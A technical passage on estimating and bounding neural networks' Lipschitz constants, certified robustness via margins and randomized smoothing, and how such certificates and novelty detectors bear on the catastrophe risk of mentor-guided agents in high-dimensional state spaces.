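If the region shrinks to a point, the local constant becomes the size of the network's gradient there. A network with several outputs has a Jacobian instead, a matrix that contains the rate of change of each output with respect to each input. The usual measure of its size is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

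*Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) also defines an effective constant, which is the largest local constant over the inputs that the data distribution can produce and their neighbourhood. Steep regions elsewhere don't matter for an agent that only receives such inputs. But if the agent's camera moves, it may receive other inputs, and then only the global constant gives a guarantee.

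### An upper and a lower bound

Computing the exact global constant is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for large networks in general. Researchers instead compute lower and upper bounds on it.

The upper bound comes from the weights. Most networks alternate between multiplying by a matrix and applying a simple activation function. A common one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so it never moves two numbers further apart. A matrix W increases distances by at most its spectral norm ‖W‖. For a network with D layers, therefore,

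K ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_D‖.

An experimenter gets the lower bound by calculating the Jacobian at many training inputs and taking the largest spectral norm. The global constant can't be smaller than this, but it is larger if the network is steeper at an untested input.

The function |x| shows how the upper bound can be too high. A two-layer network can compute it as

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), which stretches distances by √2. The second layer adds the two numbers, and its spectral norm is also √2. The product of the two norms is 2, but the true Lipschitz constant is 1 because |x| never changes faster than x. The product is too high because the second layer stretches most when both of its inputs rise together, and the first layer always makes one rise as the other falls.

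The product bound's error multiplies with depth. Taking the absolute value 20 times gives the same result as taking it once, so the true Lipschitz constant is still 1, but the product bound is 2²⁰, or about a million.

Khromov and Singh tested which bound is closer to the true Lipschitz constant by training a small network on points in a square, then computing the Jacobian norm at a million points covering the whole square. The largest norm was 144.2. The lower bound from the training points alone was 135.8, and the upper bound was 389.1.

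The factor of 10⁴⁰ comes from Khromov and Singh's measurement of ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, on 200,000 images from ImageNet. Even before training, the upper bound was about 10²⁷. They believe that the lower bound is much closer to the effective constant. To test this, they averaged pairs of the 1,000 images at which a smaller network, ResNet18, was steepest. Steepness at the averaged images rose by less than a factor of two. On CIFAR-10, adversarially altered images raised the lower bound by less than 5%, and sometimes lowered it.

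These tests make the lower bound a plausible estimate for ordinary images. A safety guarantee needs an upper bound, which the tests don't provide. The network could be steeper at inputs they missed, because the attack searched for wrong answers rather than steepness, and no sample can densely cover a space of 150,528 dimensions.

### Tighter upper bounds

For |x|, we can get the right answer by also using the fact that ReLU's slope always lies between 0 and 1. If x rises by 0.1, ReLU(x) rises by 0 to 0.1, and ReLU(−x) falls by 0 to 0.1. Their sum, |x|, changes by at most 0.1, so the Lipschitz constant is at most 1.

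*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced LipSDP, a method that applies this reasoning to many neurons at once. It writes the slope limits as quadratic inequalities and uses semidefinite programming, a kind of optimization, to find the smallest Lipschitz constant that can be proved from them. For |x|, it gives exactly 1.

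This accuracy takes a lot of computation. A version of LipSDP with one variable per layer instead of one per neuron needs less, but its bounds are looser. Fazlyab and colleagues also split deep networks into parts and multiplied the parts' constants, which brings back some of the product bound's error. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that methods based on LipSDP still scale much worse than the product bound. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (Ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) replaces the single large problem with smaller, randomly projected ones during training, and reports much better bounds at competitive accuracy on datasets up to ImageNet.

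### Training, width and noisy labels

Networks start out fairly smooth and become steeper as they learn. Khromov and Singh trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST1D, a small dataset of digit-like signals. The lower bound on the Lipschitz constant grew 63-fold during training for the network with 256 hidden neurons and 40-fold for the one with 65,536.

The effect of width is less simple. For convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, where width sets the number of channels in each layer, one training run per width gave these lower bounds:

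| Width | Largest Jacobian norm on the training images |
|---|---|
| 5 | 148 |
| 7 | 634 |
| 10 | 756 |
| 20 | 172 |
| 30 | 124 |
| 40 | 106 |

The smallest network can't fit all the training images. Networks of width near 10 have about as many parameters as there are images and can only just fit them, so the functions they learn have to bend sharply. Wider networks can fit the images with many different functions, and training tends to find a smoother one.

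Khromov and Singh then gave some of the images random labels. As they randomized more labels, the constant rose until the network could no longer memorize them, then fell. If all the labels are random and the network can't memorize any of them, the best it can do is give the same output for every input, which makes its Lipschitz constant 0. So a low constant doesn't by itself show that a network has learned the task smoothly, since a network that has learned nothing can have one too.

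### Why the constant alone can mislead

These constants describe the scores a classifier gives to each label, not its final choice. *LiST* (2026) points out that dividing all the scores by some number divides the Lipschitz constant K by the same number. If the network always picks the label with the highest score, dividing the scores by 100 lowers K by a factor of 100 without changing any of its choices.

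K matters relative to the gap between the best score and the next. The linear model in the earlier car example has a constant of 3.9 in straight-line distance, yet an image change of length 1.5 made the car accelerate because the score started at 3. A network with K = 1,000 and a score of 10,000 would have kept braking after the same change. The table of widths doesn't give these gaps, so it can't show that the network with a constant of 106 changes its choices less readily than the one with 756.

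### Why attention has no global constant

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, use a step called attention. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that the standard form, dot-product attention, has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

A transformer represents its input as a list of vectors called tokens, one for each piece of text or image patch. If we ignore the learned weight matrices, attention replaces each token with a weighted average of all tokens. To find the weights for a token, it takes that token's dot product with every token in the list, then applies softmax, which turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1.

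Suppose there are three tokens, each a single number: 0, 100 and −100.

1. The first token's scores are all 0, so each weight is 1/3 and the average is 0.
2. Now raise the first token from 0 to 0.01. Its scores become approximately 0, 1 and −1.
3. Softmax turns these into weights of about 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09.
4. The average is now about 57.5, so the output has changed 5,750 times as much as the input.

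If the other two tokens are R and −R, the slope at the starting point is (1 + 2R²)/3, which grows without limit as R increases. It grows with R² because larger tokens make the scores change faster and also lie further apart, so the same shift in weights moves the average further. Softmax doesn't cause this growth, since its own constant is 1/2. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) measured values of up to 0.4995 in the language model Qwen3 and 0.4999 in GPT-2.

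Real inputs are bounded, since pixel values have a fixed range and a language model has a finite vocabulary. Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on a bounded region, but the constant can be very large. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) cites a bound on it that, for large tokens, grows with the square of their size and the square root of their number. Making a prompt four times as long therefore doubles the bound.

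Yudin and colleagues derived a bound that also depends on the attention weights. The bound's softmax term is largest when two tokens share the weight equally, and close to zero when one token has nearly all of it. So a transformer may be especially sensitive when its attention is divided between two parts of the input. Kim and colleagues proposed computing attention scores from the distances between tokens instead of dot products, which gives attention a finite Lipschitz constant even on unbounded inputs.

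### Training with an enforced limit

Engineers can also limit the constant during training. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, did this for transformers by keeping the norm of every weight matrix below a chosen value and modifying or removing the parts that have no finite constant. With 145 million parameters, their networks predicted the next token of internet text with the following accuracy:

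| Upper bound on the constant | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 21.2% |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| None (standard transformer) | 39.4% |

The network with the bound of 10²⁶⁴ lost no accuracy, but it needed four times as much training text as the others, and its bound is too large to be useful as a guarantee. Enforcing a useful bound reduced accuracy by almost half.

The true constants may be much lower than these bounds. A transformer normally adds the output of each block of layers to the block's input. If the block has a constant of 1, the sum can have a constant of 2, and a hundred such steps give a bound of about 10³⁰. Newhouse and colleagues used weighted averages instead of sums, but the bound still grew enormously once they allowed matrix norms above 1. Yet on a sample of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value in the network with the bound of 10²⁶⁴ was 160, compared with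 148,480 in the standard transformer. The network was therefore far from the worst case on this sample, but this doesn't show how sharply its output could change on other text.

On easier tasks, a small Lipschitz constant may reduce performance only slightly. A transformer with a constant below 2 reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text and a lower prediction error than a public baseline, although Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may be poorly tuned. They also compared two simple image classifiers with 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is low for this dataset. The classifier with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 withstood attacks better than the one with a bound of 7,618.8.

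*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) presents an image classifier whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Its weight matrices are orthogonal, so they preserve the length of vectors and each has a spectral norm of exactly 1. The activation function is a variant of the absolute value, which has a constant of 1 when treated as a single step, whereas expressing it with ReLUs gives a bound of 2. The network shifts some features between neighbouring positions instead of using attention.

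Most earlier classifiers of this kind had at most 32 million parameters and did poorly on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues scaled theirs to between one and two billion parameters, and performance was still improving with size. For image classifiers, then, keeping the constant small reduces performance less than it used to.

Researchers have measured the Lipschitz constants of policies that control machines less than those of classifiers, and Khromov and Singh left reinforcement learning to future work. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) limits the constant of a walking robot's policy by dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm. If the activation functions have constants of at most 1, the product bound is 1. The policy's Lipschitz constant is the K in A + BK, because the network outputs continuous actions.

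### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that small networks can't fit noisy data smoothly. If a network with p parameters fits n noisy examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise should allow, then, up to constants and logarithms, its Lipschitz constant must be at least

√(nd/p).

With a million examples in 1,000 dimensions, nd is 10⁹. The formula gives √10, or about 3.2, for p = 10⁸, and √0.1, or about 0.32, for p = 10¹⁰. The smaller network has 100 times as many parameters as examples, which is enough to fit them, but not with a Lipschitz constant well below 3. The larger network has enough parameters to fit them smoothly, though training may not find such a fit.

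The proof works by counting functions. Suppose each label is +1 or −1 at random. When the input dimension d is large, a function with a small Lipschitz constant L has nearly the same value on most inputs, so the probability that any one fixed function of this kind matches all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can compute roughly eᵖ noticeably different functions. One of them is likely to match the labels only if p is at least about nd/L², so L must be at least about √(nd/p).

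The theorem has several conditions:

- The examples are independent, and the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, the property that a function with a small Lipschitz constant is nearly constant over most inputs. High-dimensional normal distributions have it, and the theorem also allows mixtures of distributions that do. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves versions that don't need this condition.
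- The labels are noisy, so the same input can come with different labels. Their average variance, σ², is above zero.
- The network's mean squared error on the training data is below σ² by some amount ε, so it has memorized part of the noise.
- The parameters have a limited size, and changing them slightly changes the output only by a limited amount.
- The number of dimensions is large enough relative to σ, ε and the Lipschitz constant.

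The constants and logarithms can change the bound greatly. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) gives a version with an explicit factor of ε/512. With ε = 0.2 and ideal isoperimetry, the proven minimum Lipschitz constant for p = 10⁸ falls from 3.2 to about 0.0012, and the logarithms lower it further. The law is therefore better evidence about how smoothness scales with size than about the Lipschitz constant of any particular network. Bubeck and Sellke estimate that robust ImageNet models would need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, but they describe this estimate as highly speculative.

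The measurements by Khromov and Singh fit this scaling loosely. From width 10 to width 40, the number of parameters grows about 16-fold, so the law's minimum falls by a factor of 4, while the measured lower bound fell by a factor of 7. The law applies only to networks that fit the data closely, so the rise between widths 5 and 10 doesn't contradict it.

The law may not apply to an agent that imitates a mentor. In Plaut and colleagues' model, the mentor always takes the same action in the same state, so the labels contain no noise if the agent observes the full state. A small network could then be accurate and smooth, unless the mentor's policy changes abruptly.

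### From a constant to catastrophe risk

A large Lipschitz constant allows abrupt changes in the policy hazard but doesn't prove that they occur, since the network may be steepest where two actions are equally safe. In Khromov and Singh's two-dimensional experiment, the network was steepest near the boundaries between classes. The hazard function determines whether two actions are equally safe at the boundary where an agent switches between them, but the agent's designers usually don't have this function.

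A small Lipschitz constant can itself be dangerous because it limits how much the network's action can change when its input changes. Suppose a car's braking force runs from 0 to 10, its policy has K = 1, and a pedestrian who steps into the road changes the camera image by a distance of 2. The braking force can then rise by at most 2. To brake hard enough, the car needs a policy with a larger constant or an input that changes more when the pedestrian steps out.

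An engineer using Liaw and Plaut's commit-or-abstain algorithm might derive L, the steepness of the reward, from a lower or upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. This is a problem if the two bounds are as far apart as they are for ResNet50. The lower bound may be too low, in which case the largest loss from one commitment, roughly L ln T, could be much larger than the engineer calculated. The upper bound makes the margin for variation within a cube so large that the agent would keep committing in every trusted cube, however badly the policy did there.

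The ask-for-help rule instead needs features that keep different states apart, and none of these measurements tests whether they do. Even the orthogonal matrices in Hu and colleagues' network don't ensure this, because the network then takes absolute values, which makes 2 and −2 the same number.

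## What certified robustness establishes about an agent's risk

Estimates of the Lipschitz constant are too uncertain to guarantee much about an ordinary network such as ResNet50. But engineers can build a network whose Lipschitz constant K they know in advance, then prove that its choice stays the same within some distance of a particular input. The proof is called a certificate, and the distance is called the certified radius.

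*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes being robust from having a certificate of robustness. An adversarially trained network may be hard to fool even if no one can prove it. A linear classifier always has an exact certificate, but the certified radius may be tiny.

### The margin certificate

A classifier's margin is the gap between its highest score and the next one. The certificate follows in three steps.

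1. Move the input by a distance d. The list of scores then moves by at most Kd.
2. The margin shrinks fastest if the highest score falls and the second rises by the same amount. A total movement of Kd lets each of them change by Kd/√2, so the margin shrinks by at most √2·Kd.
3. The label can't change while the margin is positive, so it stays the same for every d below margin/(√2K).

Distances here are straight-line distances, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Rescaling the scores multiplies the margin and K by the same factor, so the radius doesn't change.

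Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network, ResNet-56, has a margin of 10.2, but that margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with Lipschitz constant K = 1 has a margin of only 0.34, which gives a certified radius of about 0.24.

The network also needs training that rewards large margins, since otherwise its certified radii are valid but close to zero. GloRo training adds an extra label for abstaining, whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2Kε. A real label then scores highest only if its certified radius is greater than ε. An agent built this way could ask for help whenever the extra label scores highest.

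According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has yet used this method to certify a transformer at radii comparable to those certified for convolutional networks, because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, including a transformer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the version that most later work uses:

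1. Make many copies of the input and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
2. Classify each copy and output the most common label.
3. From the votes, calculate a lower limit pA on the probability of the winning label and an upper limit pB on the probability of any other label.
4. The winning label then stays the same within a radius of (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

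For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.33 and −2.33. The radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The proof is based on the worst classifier consistent with the votes. With two labels, it has a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction in which the input moves. If the input moves by d, the winning label's probability is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), which is above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA).

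Ford and colleagues had to assume this same flat boundary to estimate the distance to the nearest error. Here it is the worst case, so the result holds for errors of any shape. But the guarantee covers only the majority vote, and the underlying network may still misclassify an image right next to the original.

Smoothing adds random noise to a network's input, so the probability p of each label changes gradually as the input changes. Random wind or friction has the same effect on the probability of harm near a sharp threshold. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, then Φ⁻¹(p) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ however erratic the network is, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the noise drowns out small adversarial changes, but it might also drown out details that matter, such as a small spot on an X-ray.

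### The cost of sampling

The vote requires many runs of the network, while the margin certificate needs only one. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify 50,000 ImageNet images by vote, with up to 100,000 noisy copies of each, at over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. That is nearly two minutes per image, too slow for a self-driving car's braking decisions.

*RRISE* proposes training a second network to predict the outcome of the vote and calibrating its predictions with a statistical technique called conformal prediction. This would be much faster, but conformal prediction normally assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration data, which could be false if the camera has moved.

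The number of copies also limits the radius. Suppose all 10,000 copies get the same label, and the experimenter accepts a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Then pA is about 0.9993, and the radius can't exceed 3.2σ, or 1.6 for σ = 0.5. With 100,000 copies, the limit for σ = 0.5 rises only to 1.9.

If each certificate has a 0.1% chance of error, an agent that relies on a new one at each of a million steps could rely on up to 1,000 false certificates. Hu and colleagues consider this rate unacceptable for security-critical uses and object that reducing it takes many more copies. But a lower rate may be practical. For a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies, lowering the chance of error to one in a billion reduces the largest possible radius from 1.6 to 1.4. For closer votes, keeping the same precision would take about four times as many copies.

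### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

These are some of the highest certified accuracies of 2025 and 2026, counting only correctly labelled images whose certificate reaches the stated radius, next to the same classifier's accuracy on unaltered images:

| Dataset | Classifier | Radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Hu and colleagues, K = 1 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
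| CIFAR-10 | Hu and colleagues, K = 1 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing with a denoiser | 0.75 | 75.2% | 54.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothing with a denoiser | 1.0 | 75.2% | 46.6% |
| ImageNet | Hu and colleagues, K = 1 | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | Hu and colleagues, K = 1 | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing with a denoiser | 1.0 | 79% | 64% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing with a denoiser | 3.0 | 68% | 29% |

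The smoothing results come from Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. They use an image generator to remove most of the noise from each copy, then classify the result. The generator sometimes misestimates the noise and produces a distorted image, so they trained the classifier on the distortions that reduced its accuracy most.

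The 64% figure comes from certifying only 100 ImageNet images, so sampling error alone could move it by about nine percentage points either way. The ImageNet comparison with Hu and colleagues also isn't like for like, because smoothing started from a large pretrained classifier and a separate image generator.

Certified robustness has improved substantially since 2019, when the smoothed ImageNet classifiers of Cohen and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 37% at a radius of 1.0 and 12% at 3.0.

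No single network achieves all the smoothing figures for ImageNet. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognize, so accuracy on unaltered images is 79% in one row and 68% in the other. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) addresses this tradeoff by choosing the amount of noise separately for each input.

*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 85.4% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images but only 44.3% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.75. On chest X-rays, certified accuracy was 61.9% at a radius of 0.5.

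These figures also depend on correct software. Brau and colleagues describe an audit of the reference program for GloRo, which could be made to certify 98.42% of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58 even though adversarial examples existed within that distance. A common way to compute a matrix's spectral norm approaches the true value from below, so if the program stops early, K is too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues also note that the network of Hu and colleagues uses low-precision arithmetic, so the validity of its constant depends on rounding throughout the computation.

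### Stable but wrong

A certificate proves that a label is stable, whether or not it is correct. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that gets a certificate for every input because it always outputs the same label with a probability of 0.75, even though that label is mostly wrong.

An attacker can therefore present an altered image that has its own certificate for the wrong label. Cullen and colleagues also warn that publishing certified radii can help attackers by showing where adversarial examples can't be. Certified accuracy avoids the problem of wrong labels only because experimenters know the right label for each test image, whereas a deployed agent doesn't know the right labels for its inputs.

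### Certificates for agents

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) certifies both an agent's individual actions and its total reward over a run. Its agents use a network that estimates the future reward of each action, and they pick the action with the highest estimate. Smoothing these estimates gives a radius within which the agent's action stays the same. A separate procedure gives a lower bound on total reward over a fixed number of steps. *CROP* tests both methods on two Atari games, simulated highway driving and CartPole, a task in which a cart balances a pole.

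*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) bounds only total reward. The agent adds Gaussian noise to each observation before choosing an action, and the bound holds against an adversary that alters the observations by a limited amount and adapts to what has happened so far. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calculates a lower bound on the average total reward of such agents by solving an optimization problem.

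A bound on expected total reward can also bound the probability of catastrophe. If a run earns 1 when it ends without a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, its expected reward is the probability of avoiding one. Suppose this probability is 0.999 with unaltered observations and σ is 0.5. If the formula for images carries over, an adversary who alters the observations by a total distance of 0.5 can lower the probability no further than Φ(3.09 − 1), or 0.982. The guaranteed limit on risk rises from 0.1% to 1.8%.

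Such a certificate would not depend on local generalization, but someone has to measure the 0.999 figure first. Measuring it takes thousands of runs in which catastrophes can happen, so it requires a realistic simulator. The bound also covers only changes in what the agent observes, not changes in the world. If a pedestrian really steps into the road, the old runs no longer show how dangerous it is to accelerate.

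A certificate for an action doesn't have this limit, because it concerns the network's output for a given input. It holds whether an attack or a change in the world altered the input. But it doesn't show whether the action is safe.

### From a certificate to a bound on risk

Two further premises connect an action certificate to catastrophe risk. Let s' be a state for which the mentor has shown an action, and let s be any state less than r away from s'.

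1. *Constancy.* The network has a certified radius of r at s', so it chooses the same action in s as in s'.
2. *Correctness at one point.* In s', the network chooses the mentor's action, πᵐ(s'). By the first premise, it therefore chooses πᵐ(s') in s too.
3. *Transfer.* By local generalization, πᵐ(s') is at most L‖s − s'‖ less safe in s than the mentor's own action there.

Together these give, for the learned policy π,

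μ(s, π(s)) ≥ μ(s, πᵐ(s)) − L‖s − s'‖ ≥ μ(s, πᵐ(s)) − Lr.

So letting the network act unchecked anywhere in the ball adds at most Lr to the mentor's risk. The certificate comes from the network, the correct action comes from the mentor, and the transfer depends on both the world and the mentor.

In the earlier X-ray example, L was 0.02 per millimetre and the mentor left a 3.0 mm spot alone. If the network also leaves that spot alone, with a certified radius of 0.1 mm, it leaves every spot between 2.9 and 3.1 mm alone, and this adds at most 0.002 to the risk.

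Without constancy, the network might choose another action at 3.05 mm, and nothing would limit the risk of that action. The mentor is also necessary, because a network can be certified to keep making the same fatal choice. For example, an anaesthesia machine that gives every patient the same lethal dose has an unlimited certified radius.

Without local generalization, a certificate can prove that the network is dangerous. Brau and colleagues describe text certificates whose radius is measured in edits. Suppose a network correctly runs the cleanup script when the file sets `dry_run=1`, and its choice to run the script has a certified radius of one edit. Then it provably also runs the script when the file sets `dry_run=0`, which deletes the files.

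A larger radius extends the risk bound to states farther from s', where the bound is weaker. It doesn't lower the bound for any given state, because the bound depends on the state's distance to s'. If the mentor would switch actions inside the ball, the network provably will not, and the resulting error is small only if L is small.

### What the certificate adds to the two guarantees

An ask-for-help agent has a bound of Lε on each mistake even without a certificate, but a certificate can make it ask less often. If the network agrees with the mentor in a recorded state and has a certified radius of at least ε there, every action it proposes within ε of that state passes the check. Without such a certificate, the network might propose a different action in one of those states, and the agent would have to ask for help.

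An agent that relies on certificates can skip the check only if the balls cover every state it can reach. Otherwise, it still has to know whether it is inside one of the balls, which means measuring its distance from the states the mentor has seen.

A certificate helps the commit-or-abstain guarantee differently. It shows that the network's action is fixed inside a ball, so a switch between actions can't make the policy hazard jump there. But the guarantee also needs the reward to vary gradually between the balls, where the network switches actions.

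### How far the balls reach

Cohen and colleagues note that a change within a radius of 1.0 can alter one pixel by 255 steps out of 255, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. But slightly brightening the whole image can move it outside even the largest radius in the table. Raising every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by 2/255 moves it by 3.04.

Two photographs of the same scene may also be too far apart for the certificate to cover both. If the camera adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every pixel value, the two images are typically about 5.5 apart. The majority vote is designed to withstand random noise, so it would probably still be the same for both, but the certificate doesn't prove this.

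Images of different scenes are even further apart. Yang and colleagues measured the distance between CIFAR-10 images as the largest difference in any pixel value, which gives only a lower limit on straight-line distance. If two images' pixel values differ by 0.1 on average, the straight-line distance between them is at least 5.5 for CIFAR-10 and 39 for ImageNet. If the nearest neighbours among real photographs typically differ by about that much, they are more than five times as far apart as the CIFAR-10 radius of 1.0, and 13 times as far apart as the ImageNet radius of 3.0.

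A new photograph will therefore rarely fall inside a ball around an old one, unless it is nearly a duplicate. A certified accuracy of 64% means that 64% of test images are classified correctly and that the label stays the same throughout a ball around each of them. But an agent needs the mentor's answer at the centre of a ball before it can use the bound Lr there. If it has to ask the mentor about almost every new image, the certificate saves very little supervision.

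The balls fill a negligible share of the space of possible inputs. For CIFAR-10 images, one ball of radius 1 fills at most about 10⁻³⁴⁶⁵ of the space, and balls around all 50,000 training images fill at most about 10⁻³⁴⁶⁰. The distances between real photographs lead to the same conclusion, though volume is a harsher measure because nearly all of the space is static that no camera would record.

Checking the whole state space is more feasible for agents with only a few state variables. CartPole's state consists of four numbers: the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and angular speed of the pole. If each is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, 10,000 balls of radius 0.1 cover the whole space. Before deployment, an engineer could ask the mentor about all 10,000 centres and check that the network chooses the mentor's action at each one and is certified to keep choosing it throughout the ball.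 This check may fail near states where the network switches actions, because a ball that crosses the switch can't be certified.

But with L = 1, a radius of 0.1 allows an added risk of 0.1 at every step where the mentor would have acted differently. Limiting that added risk to 0.001 requires balls of radius 0.001, and covering the space in the same way would take 10¹² of them. With ten state variables instead of four, even a radius of 0.1 would require about 10¹² balls.

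An engineer could try to certify the agent's choices across a wider range of situations by measuring changes in the network's features instead of in pixels. A moved lamp or camera might then count as a small change. But the third premise would have to hold for distances between features, and it fails if a dangerous state has nearly the same features as a safe one.

### Large certificates far from familiar inputs

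A large certified radius does not by itself show that an agent is competent to act without asking. For a linear classifier with two labels, the radius is the score's distance from zero divided by the length of the weight vector. In the earlier car example, the pedestrian image had a score of 3 and the weight vector had a length of 3.9, so the certified radius is about 0.77.

An image in which every pixel value with a positive weight is 1 and every other value is 0 is meaningless static. If half the weights are positive, its score is about 753 and its certified radius is about 194, roughly 250 times the pedestrian's. Cullen and colleagues argue that only the absence of a certificate currently gives reliable information in deployment. An agent could sensibly ask for help when an input has no certificate, but it needs another way to recognize unfamiliar inputs that have one.

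## Detecting unfamiliar inputs in high-dimensional state spaces

A novelty detector, usually called an out-of-distribution detector in machine learning, scores how much an input differs from past data. The ask-for-help rule assumes a perfect detector, which gives the exact distance from the current state to the nearest recorded state in which the mentor took the proposed action. In the conference paper, Plaut and colleagues suggest that an existing detector's score could replace this distance. But existing detectors measure something else, and even the exact distance is of little use in a state space with many dimensions.

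### What existing detectors measure

Most detectors for neural networks compute their score in one of these ways:

- *Output confidence.* A classifier gives each label a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For scores of 5, 1 and 0 the highest probability is 0.98, and for scores of 2, 1.5 and 1 it is 0.51. The detector takes a low value as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. Variants use the highest raw score, or the entropy of the probabilities.
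- *Feature distance.* The detector measures how far the network's features for the new input lie from its features for the training inputs.
- *Density.* A generative model, which learns to imitate the training data, estimates how probable the new input is under the distribution that produced them.

A common measure of feature distance is the Mahalanobis distance. Let φ(s) be the features of state s, v_c the average features of class c, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary around their class averages. The squared distance to class c is

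(φ(s) − v_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(s) − v_c),

and the detector uses the smallest value over all classes. The factor Σ⁻¹ measures each difference in units of its usual variation. If one feature typically varies by 10 and another by 0.1, a difference of 1 is negligible in one and enormous in the other.

These scores normally ignore the proposed action. In the earlier braking example, the mentor had braked at 0.50 and accelerated at 0.90, and the network proposed to accelerate at 0.51. A detector that compares 0.51 with all past states finds 0.50 nearby and lets the car accelerate. An engineer could instead measure the distance to the average features of states in which the mentor accelerated. This may not help much, because a network that wrongly proposes to accelerate has probably computed features close to that average.

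The scores also have no fixed relation to risk. Local generalization limits the added risk to L times a distance, so it doesn't apply to a score that isn't a distance, such as a softmax probability of 0.98. Engineers therefore choose the detector's threshold from data, often so that it accepts 95% of familiar inputs.

### What the exact distance costs in queries

Suppose an agent could compute the exact distance. The journal paper's limit on queries is on the order of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so the share of steps with a query is about

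T^(−1/(2n+2)),

ignoring constants. Over a million steps, this is 10% for n = 2, 53% for n = 10 and 93% for n = 100. The conference paper's weaker bound gives 72% for n = 10. To bring the share down to 10%, the agent has to run for 10^(2n+2) steps, which is a million for n = 2 but 10²² for n = 10.

This exponent arises because the agent has to gather information throughout an n-dimensional space, not because catastrophe is possible. Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko's 2012 regret bound has exactly the same exponent. It applies to agents that can recover from any error but still have to gather information throughout the space.

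The formula leaves out constants that make the agent ask even more often. Suppose states are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1. For n = 10 and a million steps, the recommended threshold ε is 0.28. A ball of that radius fills about nine millionths of the cube, so the agent needs roughly 77,000 recorded states with the proposed action before half of all new states have a match. For n = 100, the threshold is 0.87 and the agent needs more than 10⁴⁵ recorded states, so it would ask practically every time rather than the 93% of the time that the formula gives.

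These thresholds are also too loose to keep the agent safe. With L = 1, a threshold of 0.28 allows each mistake to add 28 percentage points to the risk.

### Why distances become alike

In many dimensions, a state's nearest neighbour may be hardly closer than any other state. We can calculate this for two states whose coordinates are independent and uniform between 0 and 1:

1. In one coordinate, the squared difference is 1/6 on average, with a standard deviation of √(7/180), or about 0.197.
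2. The squared distance is the sum over n coordinates, so its average is n/6 and its standard deviation is 0.197√n.
3. The standard deviation divided by the average is therefore about 1.18/√n, which goes to zero as n grows.

| Dimensions n | Recommended threshold ε for a million steps | Typical distance between two states | Relative spread of the squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 84% |
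| 10 | 0.28 | 1.3 | 37% |
| 100 | 0.87 | 4.1 | 12% |
| 150,528 | 1.0 | 158 | 0.3% |

The last row describes 224 by 224 pixel colour images of random static. The distance between two such images averages about 158, with a standard deviation of only 0.24. Even the nearest of a million recorded images is less than 1% closer than an average one, so a detector that misjudges distances by 1% could easily pick the wrong neighbour.

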